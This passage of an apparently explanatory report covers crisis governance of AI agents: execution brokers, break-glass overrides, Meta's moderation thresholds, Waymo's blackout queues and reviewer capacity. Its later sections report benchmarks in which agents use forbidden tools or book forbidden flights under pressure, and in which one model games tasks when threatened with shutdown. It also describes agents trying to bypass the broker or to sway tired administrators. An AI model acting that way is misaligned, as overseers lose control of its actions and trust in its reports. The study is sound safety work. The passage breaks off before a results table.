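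Oktenli therefore wants a mechanism outside the AI system to decide whether an action may proceed. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. This default should cover only high-stakes actions, so that urgent, reversible ones can go ahead.

Qin and colleagues built a governance layer for robots and proved that every command passes two checks before it reaches the robot, assuming the robot accepts commands only from the layer. The experiment's logs showed no command that had bypassed the checks, but the layer still missed 3.8 percent of unauthorised actions, presumably because they passed the checks. A governance layer therefore needs correct rules as well as a check on every action.

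He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, designed a checkpoint for agents that manage cloud systems. The agents have no passwords or keys of their own for changing those systems. A program called the broker makes each change for them:

1. The agent proposes a specific change, such as opening one port in a firewall to a range of internal addresses.
2. A separate service checks the proposal against the organisation's policy and signs a certificate for it.
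3. When the agent asks for the change, the broker checks that the signature is genuine, that the request matches the certificate, and that the certificate is current and unused. It also checks whether the target system has changed since the approval.
4. The broker obtains a temporary credential limited to that change. It lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud.
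5. The broker makes the change and signs a record of the result.

Each certificate also carries the number of the current "revocation epoch". Raising that number cancels every unused certificate, which would be useful when a crisis begins. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion of a backup at 2:00, the company declares a crisis at 2:05, and the agent gets to the task at 2:10. Without a fresh check, the agent would delete the backup even though the crisis list forbids it. Shajari's framework uses a similar number to reject a trade that was approved before the agent's limits changed. In He and Yu's tests, the broker took an average of 2.6 seconds, and at most 5.2, to start rejecting all the old certificates.

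He and Yu sketch a proof that an agent cannot change a live system without a valid certificate for that exact change. They go through the ways an agent might try, such as bypassing the broker or reusing an old certificate, and show that a check would stop each one. The proof assumes that the cloud platform refuses changes from any source other than the broker and that nobody has compromised the broker, its records or the signing keys.

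They also tested the broker against nine kinds of attack or fault, with 1,000 cases of each, and it blocked every case. Since they designed the broker to stop these attacks, the result mainly shows that the software follows its rules. The broker would still carry out a harmful change that had a valid certificate. The checks typically added 28 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 137 on Amazon's cloud, far less than the two minutes a reviewer takes.

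If the broker loses contact with the service that issues epoch numbers, it starts rejecting every request after five seconds. This could be a problem in a crisis, because an intruder who cut that connection would stop the agents from disconnecting infected machines.

### Break-glass overrides

For situations like this, organisations need a break-glass override, which is an emergency way to bypass a normal restriction. Only named people may use it, and every use leaves a record. The legal exceptions for nuclear plants and pilots determine who may use such an override, but engineers still have to build it so that an AI agent cannot.

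He and Yu's override works as follows:

1. A certified operator signs an emergency request with a key that no agent can access.
2. The broker checks the signature against its list of administrators' keys. It also checks that a separate emergency policy permits the change.
3. If both checks succeed, the broker makes the change, sends an alert and adds a permanent entry to its records.

The emergency policy is valuable because it limits what even an administrator can do. However, neither the proof nor any of the nine test scenarios covers the override, so the evidence is weakest for the part of the design that matters most in an emergency. The override also depends on the broker. If the broker failed, the company would need another way in, such as a sealed set of credentials in a safe.

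An agent that cannot use the key can still try to persuade someone who has it. A tired administrator might sign any change an agent describes as urgent, so the signing screen should show the exact change and the machines it affects. The administrator then doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, concentrate on how much an override should reveal. Their design is for clinicians who need the health records of a patient who cannot give consent:

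1. The clinician logs in and identifies the patient biometrically. Medical devices send readings such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
2. Software applies fixed rules to the readings to work out which emergencies are happening, such as cardiac arrest or a lack of oxygen.
3. A fixed table links each emergency to labels on the patient's records, and the software collects all the labels that apply.
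4. A separate authority checks the request and issues a signed digital token. The token names the clinician, the patient and the permitted labels, and it expires after a limited time.
5. The record system releases only records with at least one of those labels, and logs the use of the token.

The software never checks the patient's consent settings, so an old refusal cannot block urgent care. The table sets the only limit on disclosure.

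Muslim and Grégoire simulated six emergencies with artificial records. With 500 records, the system withheld between 78 percent (trauma) and 93 percent (low blood sugar) of them. With 1,000, it withheld 85 to 96 percent.

They conclude that the system preserves the essential information, but they measured only the share it released. A system that released nothing would have scored 100 percent. For example, the only mention of a trauma patient's blood thinner might be in a record labeled "stroke", which the doctor would see only if the table linked trauma to strokes. A better test would be to ask emergency doctors which records they needed and count how many of those the system withheld.

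The company could combine the two designs. A named person would open the emergency route, and the access would cover only the affected machines and expire after a few hours. An agent investigating the attack could then read the mailboxes of only those people whose laptops were infected.

### Meta's moderation thresholds in October 2023

Changing a single number can also change a system's permissions. Meta uses classifiers that estimate how likely a post or comment is to break its rules. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software can act without a person. Lowering the threshold lets it act on more posts, even though the list of actions stays the same.

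The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) reported that after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta managers strengthened the filters against hateful comments, then strengthened them again only for the Palestinian territories. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, the threshold fell from 80 to 40 percent in the region and then to 25 percent for Palestinians. The Intercept (2023) also reported the 80 and 25 percent figures, citing the Journal. A Meta spokesperson told the Journal that more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules.

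If the estimates were accurate, one in five comments with a score of 80 percent would be innocent, compared with three in four at 25 percent. The real error rate may have been higher, because the Journal found that Meta's tools had trouble with the Palestinian dialect of Arabic and sometimes lacked enough Hebrew data.

The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts are binding on Meta, reviewed two removals that December. It reported that Meta had lowered thresholds under its policies on graphic content, hate speech, incitement to violence, and bullying. Meta did this because violent posts had surged, and the change reduced the risk of missing harmful posts when there were too few human reviewers. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify exceptional temporary measures, but it overturned both removals.

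One of the posts was a video that appeared to show dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision explains that software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, with no human review at either stage. The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the removal. But the software rejected the appeal because its classifiers showed "a high confidence level", so it might have removed the video under the old threshold too. The clearer mistake was to let the same kind of software decide the appeal.

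The other video showed an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. The Board agreed with Meta's initial policy of removing such images to protect hostages, but found that Meta should have allowed them sooner when people shared them to condemn the attack or report the news. Meta made this exception around 20 October, at first only for accounts on a special list that it used to prevent mistaken removals, and extended it to other users on 16 November. A crisis exception should depend on what someone is posting and why, not on whether their account is on a privileged list.

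Meta reduced the harm from some mistakes. When its software removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to break the rules, Meta withheld the "strikes" that can lead to an account's suspension. Another mild option would have been a warning screen, which Meta added to both videos when it restored them. However, its automated systems did not appear able to apply one to graphic posts that condemned violence. If removal is the only automatic response, lowering the threshold for action leads to more removals.

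Meta already had a crisis policy at the time, the *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023), which it had created on the Board's recommendation to respond quickly and consistently while staying flexible. The protocol remains in use, but Meta has since scaled back its routine moderation. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) explains that in January 2025 the company began to require much higher confidence before most removals. Its automated systems now concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For less severe violations, Meta waits for a user to report the post.

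In 2025 Meta applied the protocol to the fighting in eastern Congo. It gave reviewers more guidance, checked the keywords it used to find harmful posts, and used a policy for temporary high-risk locations that targets specific kinds of potentially violent content. It also consulted local organisations about false claims that could lead to physical harm. These measures are more precise than lowering the threshold for a whole population, but Meta has not shown how many mistakes they caused.

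The Oversight Board still sees gaps. Its *Multiple Case Decision* on two posts about Syria noted that Meta allowed calls for violence against listed armed groups but not against regular armies, and asked for a way to correct such imbalances during a crisis. In another case, the Oversight Board (2026) found that the protocol should have led to better support for fact-checkers during a conflict.

Meta's account of its 2025 crisis responses gives no confidence thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how far Meta would lower them in another emergency. Routine removals now require more confidence than before, so lowering the threshold to 25 percent again would be an even bigger change than it was in 2023. Meta could set a minimum threshold for crises in advance, after testing how many innocent posts that threshold would remove in each language.

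## Keeping human oversight fast enough when requests surge

Even with a good list of permitted actions, a person must still approve some requests, and in a crisis these can arrive faster than people can answer them. Approval then adds delay without protecting anyone. Waymo's robotaxis ran into this problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and the company later described the day to its regulator in some detail.

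### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistance agent, a person at an operations centre, to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. The agent advises the car but does not drive it.

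According to Waymo's 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but for several hours its cars crossed them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above the usual level and answers slowed down, so some cars sat at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. At 5:46 p.m., before the suspension, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

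Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the blacked-out area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", the regulator's term for stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

The larger number, more than 1,500, counts stops by Waymo robotaxis, and one car can stop several times. At most 829 different vehicles could have been involved, with an average of just under two stops each. Many accounts misread the number as a count of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, also reports that over 1,500 stalled.

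Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. Both points are fair, but the 96 percent figure reflects only how the stops ended, regardless of how long they lasted, so a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes before driving on counts as a success. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic.

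The city's account of the same evening is more serious. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's emergency director said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all.

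Waymo's version differs mainly in emphasis. A spokesman told KQED that the company knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, and of two cases where first responders moved a car. In its January filing, Waymo declined to speculate about what first responders had experienced, and argued that the event raised no safety issue that needed new rules. At the hearing in March, the company apologised and accepted full responsibility for the communication gaps.

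### Why one event overloads everyone

Waymo introduced the confirmation check as a precaution when its fleet was small. The check is a very small burden in ordinary traffic because cars request confirmation at different times and for unrelated reasons, such as a delivery van or a fallen branch. During the blackout, hundreds of cars requested confirmation at the same time for the same reason.

In the hypothetical company with 200 agents and three reviewers, waiting times depend heavily on when requests arrive. On a quiet day the agents send 40 requests an hour at random times, and the average request waits about 13 seconds before a reviewer opens it. If the same 40 requests all arrived at once, and the same three reviewers spent exactly two minutes on each, the average wait would be over 12 minutes.

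*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies remote support for driverless cars in a system where a confused car sends many simulated versions of its situation to different operators at once, so that work arrives in batches. A large support centre normally has an advantage over a small one because random peaks and lulls tend to cancel out. But the paper proves that when the batches and the number of operators grow together, the queue still jumps with each batch and drains in between, and the jumps do not shrink relative to the size of the centre. In a blackout, the batch would come from many cars rather than one, but the same reasoning suggests that hiring operators in proportion to the fleet won't remove the surges.

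Daw and colleagues also distinguish two staffing targets, which are identical when requests arrive one at a time. A centre can aim to have at least one operator free when a batch of requests arrives, or enough operators free to start on the whole batch at once. A fleet company that used the second target to plan for a blackout would need hundreds of operators who would be idle on most days.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* adds that about half are in the United States and half in the Philippines. The US staff include a special team that deals with collisions and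 the police.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends not just on the ratio but also on how often cars ask for help and how long an answer takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. The February figure is also out of date. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reports that the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 by October 2026 and that Waymo planned to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. A fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty at the February ratio.

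Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in assistance requests that slowed confirmations also delayed its answers to first responders who called the hotline. The people best able to report a blocked fire truck therefore had to wait because of the same problem they were calling about. California now requires an answer within 30 seconds, which is hard to guarantee unless the hotline keeps its staff when other work surges.

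### Calculating the wait

An operator can estimate these delays before a crisis. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, uses a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait before a person looks at a request:

W = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of requests each can handle in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. P is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a new request arrives. A second formula, Erlang C, gives P from the same three numbers. The model assumes that requests arrive independently and that review times vary randomly around their average.

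On the company's quiet day, three reviewers (c) can each handle 30 requests an hour (μ), and 40 requests arrive each hour (λ). About 18 percent of requests arrive when all three reviewers are busy, so the average wait (W) is 0.18 / (90 − 40) hours, or 13 seconds.

During the attack, λ is 300 and the denominator becomes negative. The formula no longer applies because the queue never settles. The backlog then follows simpler bookkeeping, which *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses to simulate teams of people and AI agents:

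new backlog = old backlog + requests that arrive − requests that people clear

The backlog grows by 210 requests an hour, so after 30 minutes a new request has 105 ahead of it and will wait about 70 minutes. After an hour, the wait will be 140 minutes.

The company can hire or borrow more reviewers, or it can send them fewer requests. Ten reviewers could keep pace only if they never had to wait for a request, but requests arrive unevenly, so the company needs at least 11. It could instead pre-authorise 80 percent of the requests. The crisis list, which pre-authorises the agents to disconnect infected machines, would cover that share if 220 of the 300 requests concern laptops and 20 concern servers.

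| Arrangement | Requests an hour needing review | Reviewers | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 40 | 3 | 13 seconds |
| Attack, no changes | 300 | 3 | 70 minutes after half an hour, and rising |
| Attack, more reviewers | 300 | 11 | 82 seconds |
| Attack, more reviewers | 300 | 12 | 27 seconds |
| Attack, laptops pre-authorised | 80 | 3 | 4.8 minutes |
| Attack, laptops and servers pre-authorised | 60 | 3 | 53 seconds |
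| Attack, laptops pre-authorised | 80 | 4 | 34 seconds |

When reviewers are almost fully occupied, small changes in workload or staffing greatly affect waiting times. With only the laptops pre-authorised, the three reviewers can just keep up, but the average wait is almost five minutes. Removing another 20 requests an hour or adding a fourth reviewer cuts it to under a minute. If an operator plans only enough capacity to keep up, the queue will stay stable but requests will still wait too long.

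These averages assume a settled queue, but a company that reacts late starts with a backlog. Suppose it acts after half an hour, when 105 requests are waiting. Eleven reviewers can clear 330 requests an hour while 300 more arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour and takes three and a half hours to clear. Pre-authorisation also applies to requests already in the queue. If they are the same mix as the new ones, 84 of the 105 no longer need a reviewer, and the remaining 21 take about 42 minutes to clear. Pre-authorisation therefore works far sooner, even though the two remedies look similar in the table.

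It also relies more on rules that people wrote in advance, and there is some evidence against doing so. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. But people who reviewed actions one by one still explicitly approved most of those that went too far. The company should have its security engineers write and test the crisis list before an attack, rather than expect reviewers to improvise one during it.

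### Which requests people should see

Another reason not to send everything to a reviewer is that reviewers get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but after a set number of reviews, its reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. A separate program scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer.

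When the reviewer could handle 25 requests before tiring, sending every action for review let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending only 64 percent of actions lowered that to 42 percent. With a capacity of 50, the best share to send was 72 percent, which reduced the dangerous actions that got through from 39 to 22 percent.

Turan points out that this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer also never recovers. Each of the company's reviewers handles over 100 requests in an ordinary eight-hour day, so with a capacity of 25, they would reach the minimum well before the day ended. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but routine approvals may plausibly use up attention that reviewers need for dangerous requests.

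An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a policy that sent 88 percent of routine actions for review missed the malicious one 40 percent of the time when the attacker added 50 harmless actions. A policy that sent only 26 percent missed none until the attacker had added about 100. Sending fewer routine actions for review therefore helps, but an attacker who can generate 100 harmless requests can probably generate 300.

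*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed that load, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Pausing is the easiest of these to overlook. Many of the 200 agents do routine work that can wait until the attack is over, and a paused agent sends no requests.

For the requests that remain, operators have several further options.

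**Triage** means answering the most urgent requests first. If an agent asks to cut off a branch office when 105 other requests are waiting, it will wait 70 minutes if reviewers answer requests in order of arrival. If its request goes to the front of the queue, it will wait about 40 seconds, the average time until one of the three reviewers finishes. Reviewers still clear the same number of requests, so the less urgent ones wait longer. Fixed rules should set priorities based on the type of action and how fast the harm grows, not on whether an agent calls its request urgent.

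Requests can also depend on one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing one car may then free five more, while answering the car at the back achieves nothing. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause delays beyond those caused by a staff shortage, though he presents this as speculation about what happened in San Francisco. Waymo told the supervisors that it has since created some kind of triage system.

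**Batching** combines requests with a common cause into one question. If 60 requests fall into 12 groups of five and each group takes four minutes to review, reviewers spend 48 minutes instead of the 120 they would spend reviewing each request separately. But a wrong answer then affects five machines, so the reviewer should see what the requests in a group have in common and be able to remove any that looks different.

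**Sampling** suits the actions that agents take without asking. Checking a random tenth of the 240 pre-authorised actions each hour would mean 24 reviews, or 48 minutes of work. If the three reviewers did this alongside their 60 requests, with equal priority, the average wait would rise from 53 seconds to almost nine minutes, so a fourth person should do it. If the agents were wrong 10 percent of the time, an hour's sample would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one mistake, and several hours of samples would give a useful estimate of the error rate. However, if only one of the 240 actions were a disastrous mistake, the sample would have a 90 percent chance of missing it.

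**Review after the fact** can cover every action that someone can still undo, and software developers already use it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115. These developers set limits beforehand, watched the agent or checked its work afterwards, and how closely they checked depended partly on time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. A company should not make an action automatic just because its reviewers approved it 200 times during an attack.

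### When nobody answers

Any system that waits for approval needs a rule for what happens if no answer comes. *SARC* requires every approval request to have a deadline, based on how long the action can wait or how soon someone must reverse it. If nobody answers by then, the system must treat the action as denied. In its example, an agent asks a manager to approve an order of at least €50,000 and drops the order if no answer comes within ten minutes. The argument for this rule is that if silence counted as approval, actions would go ahead without human approval whenever people were too busy to answer.

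When no one answers a request to make a purchase, refusal is the right default, since a company rarely suffers much from buying something a day later. Refusal is less suitable for a robotaxi, because the car may be in the way. A Waymo car that received no answer in effect refused by staying still where other drivers and fire engines needed to pass.

A better default is a safe state, a condition the system can enter and stay in without causing further harm. For a car, this usually means leaving the flow of traffic and parking. The industry calls a similar idea a minimal risk condition, and Smith has long argued that its definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, if a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably does not qualify for the level of automation its maker assigns to it. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars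 often pull over if they cannot reach a remote operator in time. A car already in the middle of a junction may have nowhere to go, so it should resolve any question for the operator before it enters.

The expected-loss rule determines the right default for the hypothetical company. If nobody has answered by the deadline, a timely human decision is no longer possible, so the agent should act only if its expected loss, mW (its error rate times the cost of a wrong action), is less than L, the cost of a late response, which is 20. For wiping a server, mW is 50, so the agent should refuse by default. For cutting off a branch office, mW is between 5 and 10, so the agent should go ahead.

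The company had kept the branch-office decision with its reviewers because it could not be sure of the agents' error rate. A good default gives it a better option than either of the original ones. If a reviewer decides whenever there is time, and the agent acts only in the three cases in ten when there is not, the expected loss is:

(0.7 × 0.02 × 50) + (0.3 × m × 50)

This is 2.2 if the agent is wrong 10 percent of the time and 3.7 if it is wrong 20 percent. The figure is 6.7 if the decision is left entirely to reviewers and 5 to 10 if it is left entirely to the agent. The calculation assumes that acting at the deadline still prevents the harm, so the deadline has to leave the agent enough time to finish.

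If the agents act by default when a request goes unanswered, rather than refusing, an intruder could flood the queue and then get them to cut off one office after another. The company should therefore allow this default only for reversible actions, limit how many can go ahead in an hour, and notify a person each time. It should also have the agents withdraw requests that no longer apply. Otherwise reviewers with a 70-minute queue will spend part of their time on machines that somebody has already disconnected.

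### Waymo's fixes and the lost safeguard

Waymo has changed both how it detects a surge and how many requests its cars send. According to the January filing, a sudden increase in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. This might have greatly shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. But the alert would not have gone off in the five hours before the surge, when signals were already failing but the queue was still normal. An alert triggered by the cause of a surge, such as failing signals, gives more warning than one triggered by the queue.

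The other change addresses the cause more directly. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets it inform every car there why the signals are dark and reduces the number of confirmation requests. This is in effect batching, since one answer about whether the power is out replaces hundreds of separate ones. The company also said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but its representatives could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added.

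Marking a blackout on a map addresses only one cause of disruption and does not help with a traffic jam. Later, on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in heavy traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of battery power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

Waymo did rather better in a storm on 18 November. It followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused its service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Two cars still got into trouble on flooded streets, and one blocked an intersection. Having fewer cars on the road limits a surge in requests whatever its cause, and may be the cheapest measure available during a predictable emergency.

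One objection to sending fewer requests is that each one was a safeguard. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced the checks out of "an abundance of caution", and it is now removing some of them so that its cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. A person answering a request might have noticed a police officer directing traffic or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, whereas the blackout marker only indicates why the light is out.

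How much safety the company has given up depends on how often a remote agent answered "no" when the car would otherwise have gone. Waymo has the data to work this out but has not published the result. It emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it does not separate the crossings a person confirmed from those the cars made alone, so the total is weak evidence of how the cars will do with fewer checks.

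The checks were also less reliable than they might seem. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Remote answers are a poor safeguard if they are sometimes wrong and leave a car waiting in a junction for several minutes. On balance, Waymo was right to remove the shared question about the power. It should keep the questions about individual junctions, at least when a car detects a person directing traffic, and publish how often agents answer "no".

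Some critics want more human capacity as well as fewer requests. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Backup staff would have helped in December, when the cars could reach the remote agents but the agents were too busy. But an earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, and the cars would then be unable to reach any agents and would depend entirely on their default behavior.

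## Testing the AI and its overseers under crisis conditions

Years of ordinary driving provide little evidence about whether a robotaxi's default behaviour works in an earthquake, and the company cannot wait for an earthquake to find out. An AI system can do worse in a crisis for two separate reasons. It may become less able to do the work, for example because the data are poor or the task takes more steps. It may also become less likely to follow its rules, because following them now means failing at the task.

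AI agents that analyse maps and satellite images may be less capable in a crisis than in routine work. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for these agents. On one benchmark, the strongest models scored 22 to 25 percent on disaster assessment, compared with 40 to 54 percent on urban and environmental tasks. On another, which has only disaster tasks, the best agent scored 7 percentage points below an expert's sequence of steps on tasks with two or three steps, and 56 points below on tasks with 11 or more. Disaster tasks may simply be harder, but an emergency service that relied on the routine scores would still expect too much of the agents.

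Rule-breaking is harder to predict, because an agent can know a rule, follow it for months and then break it under pressure.

### Forbidden tools

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, measured how often twelve models chose a forbidden tool. Each of their 979 scenarios gives an agent a job in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or "self-proliferation", which covers behaviour such as copying itself. The agent has two simulated tools that can finish the job. One is safe. The other is harmful, and the instructions name it, forbid it and describe the damage it would do. A trial works as follows:

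1. The agent receives its task and has up to 12 turns to gather information, send messages or use a tool.
2. The safe tool always returns an error. The agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, so there is nothing for it to fix.
3. If the agent gives up or runs out of turns, it receives a message that adds pressure, and it has up to 12 more turns. There are 12 such messages, and later ones come from more senior people.
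4. The trial ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or finishes the last round. A single use counts as a failure.

Each trial applies one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own survival, offers of more power, or signs that nobody is checking. The deadlines shrink from more than six months to less than an hour.

On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 percent by the end of the pressure messages. The five models that did best without pressure are the most informative:

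| Model | No pressure | After up to 12 pressure messages | Same, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the rule at almost the same rate without pressure, but Gemini broke it more than six times as often as Claude under pressure. An operator who compared them only in routine conditions could not have told which was safer in an emergency.

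When the researchers asked the models whether they could use the harmful tool, the models said no in more than 99 percent of cases, so ignorance of the rule does not explain these results. The tool's name, however, strongly affected how often the models failed. In one scenario, the researchers replaced a name that mentioned forcing "privilege escalation" with one that mentioned enabling direct access to logs. Changes of this kind raised the failure rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8 to 59.3 percent, even though the tools and the warnings stayed the same. The hypothetical company with 200 agents should therefore test them with the tool names they will actually see.

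Part of the increase under pressure may come from repetition. GPT-4o misused the tool in 4.7 percent of scenarios in the round without pressure. If the chance had stayed at 4.7 percent in each of the 13 rounds, the total could have reached:

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ = 46.5 percent

This is almost exactly GPT-4o's score, so the growing pressure might have had little effect on its result. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39 percent, half its actual score, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. A comparison group that received 12 neutral messages would separate the effect of repetition from that of pressure. The scores also don't estimate how often agents would break rules in a real emergency, where the safe tool would sometimes work.

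*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind. Its agents made economic decisions, such as setting wages or trading, over 30 periods. The performance target kept rising in one run and stayed fixed in a matched run. Some agents that followed the rules at first began to break them as the target rose.

The researchers also tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, on 828 separate decisions. The models broke a rule in 8.5 to 40.6 percent of the actions they took. In one group of cases, a trading agent could hold only a limited amount of an asset. None of the eight models exceeded the limit when a user asked for a trade that would do so, but two exceeded it more than 90 percent of the time when nobody asked and the agent had a target for returns. A test that only had people ask agents to break rules would have missed these violations.

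*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 recent models and nine of their predecessors in 40 scenarios that pressured them to meet performance targets. Rates of constraint violations ranged from zero to 62.8 percent, and some newer generations had higher rates than older ones. Afterwards, the models often rated their own actions as unethical.

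Pressure can make an agent look better. In *SysAdmin* (2026), GPT-5.2 completed 57 percent of its tasks under ordinary conditions and 75 percent under a combination of pressures that included a threat to shut it down. It also gamed the tasks most often in that condition, passing the formal test for success without doing the job as intended. Grok-4-fast tended to give up on hard tasks instead, which was more honest but lowered its completion rate. A manager who counted completed tasks would therefore have preferred gaming the tasks to giving up on them. The experiment had only 10 runs per condition, so the exact differences are uncertain.

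### Pressure that builds up

An urgent prompt puts pressure on an agent through words, usually all at once, but events can also create pressure gradually. During a cyberattack, an agent might try three permitted ways to stop the intruder, find that each one fails, and then wait for a reviewer who doesn't answer. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) calls this agentic pressure. It depends on what has happened to the agent so far, so two copies of the same model with the same instructions can be under different amounts of pressure.

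In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. but may not book flights. It searches for trains and finds that the fastest arrives five hours late. After several more attempts, it confirms that no permitted route will work. It then reasons that the traveller's need is urgent and books a flight as an exception. It should have explained that the task was impossible.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. When the researchers removed the language about urgency, the agent reached the same dead end but refused to book the flight, so the wording was part of the cause. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that their main experiments create pressure through text. In a preliminary test that came closer to the idea, trip-planning tasks ran to more than 50 steps with unreliable tools and no urgent messages. Agents satisfied fewer of their constraints, but some may have lost track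 of the rules in a long record.

The main experiment covered trip planning, web browsing, general tool use and a medical scenario. It measured safety adherence, the average share of applicable rules an agent followed at each step. GPT-4o's adherence fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. This fits Jiang and Tang's conclusion that capable agents trade safety for success, but of the other four models tested, only Llama 3 70B also succeeded more often under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell the most, and it also achieved fewer of its goals.

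They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because stronger models wrote more elaborate justifications for breaking rules. The models' behaviour supports this less clearly, since GPT-4o lost 23 percent of its initial adherence and Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, lost 24 percent.

The researchers tried four remedies. They repeated the rules prominently in the instructions, or had the agent check its own plan for violations. A third remedy, which they call pressure isolation, keeps the part of the agent that makes decisions from seeing urgent messages and failed attempts. These are the adherence scores under high pressure:

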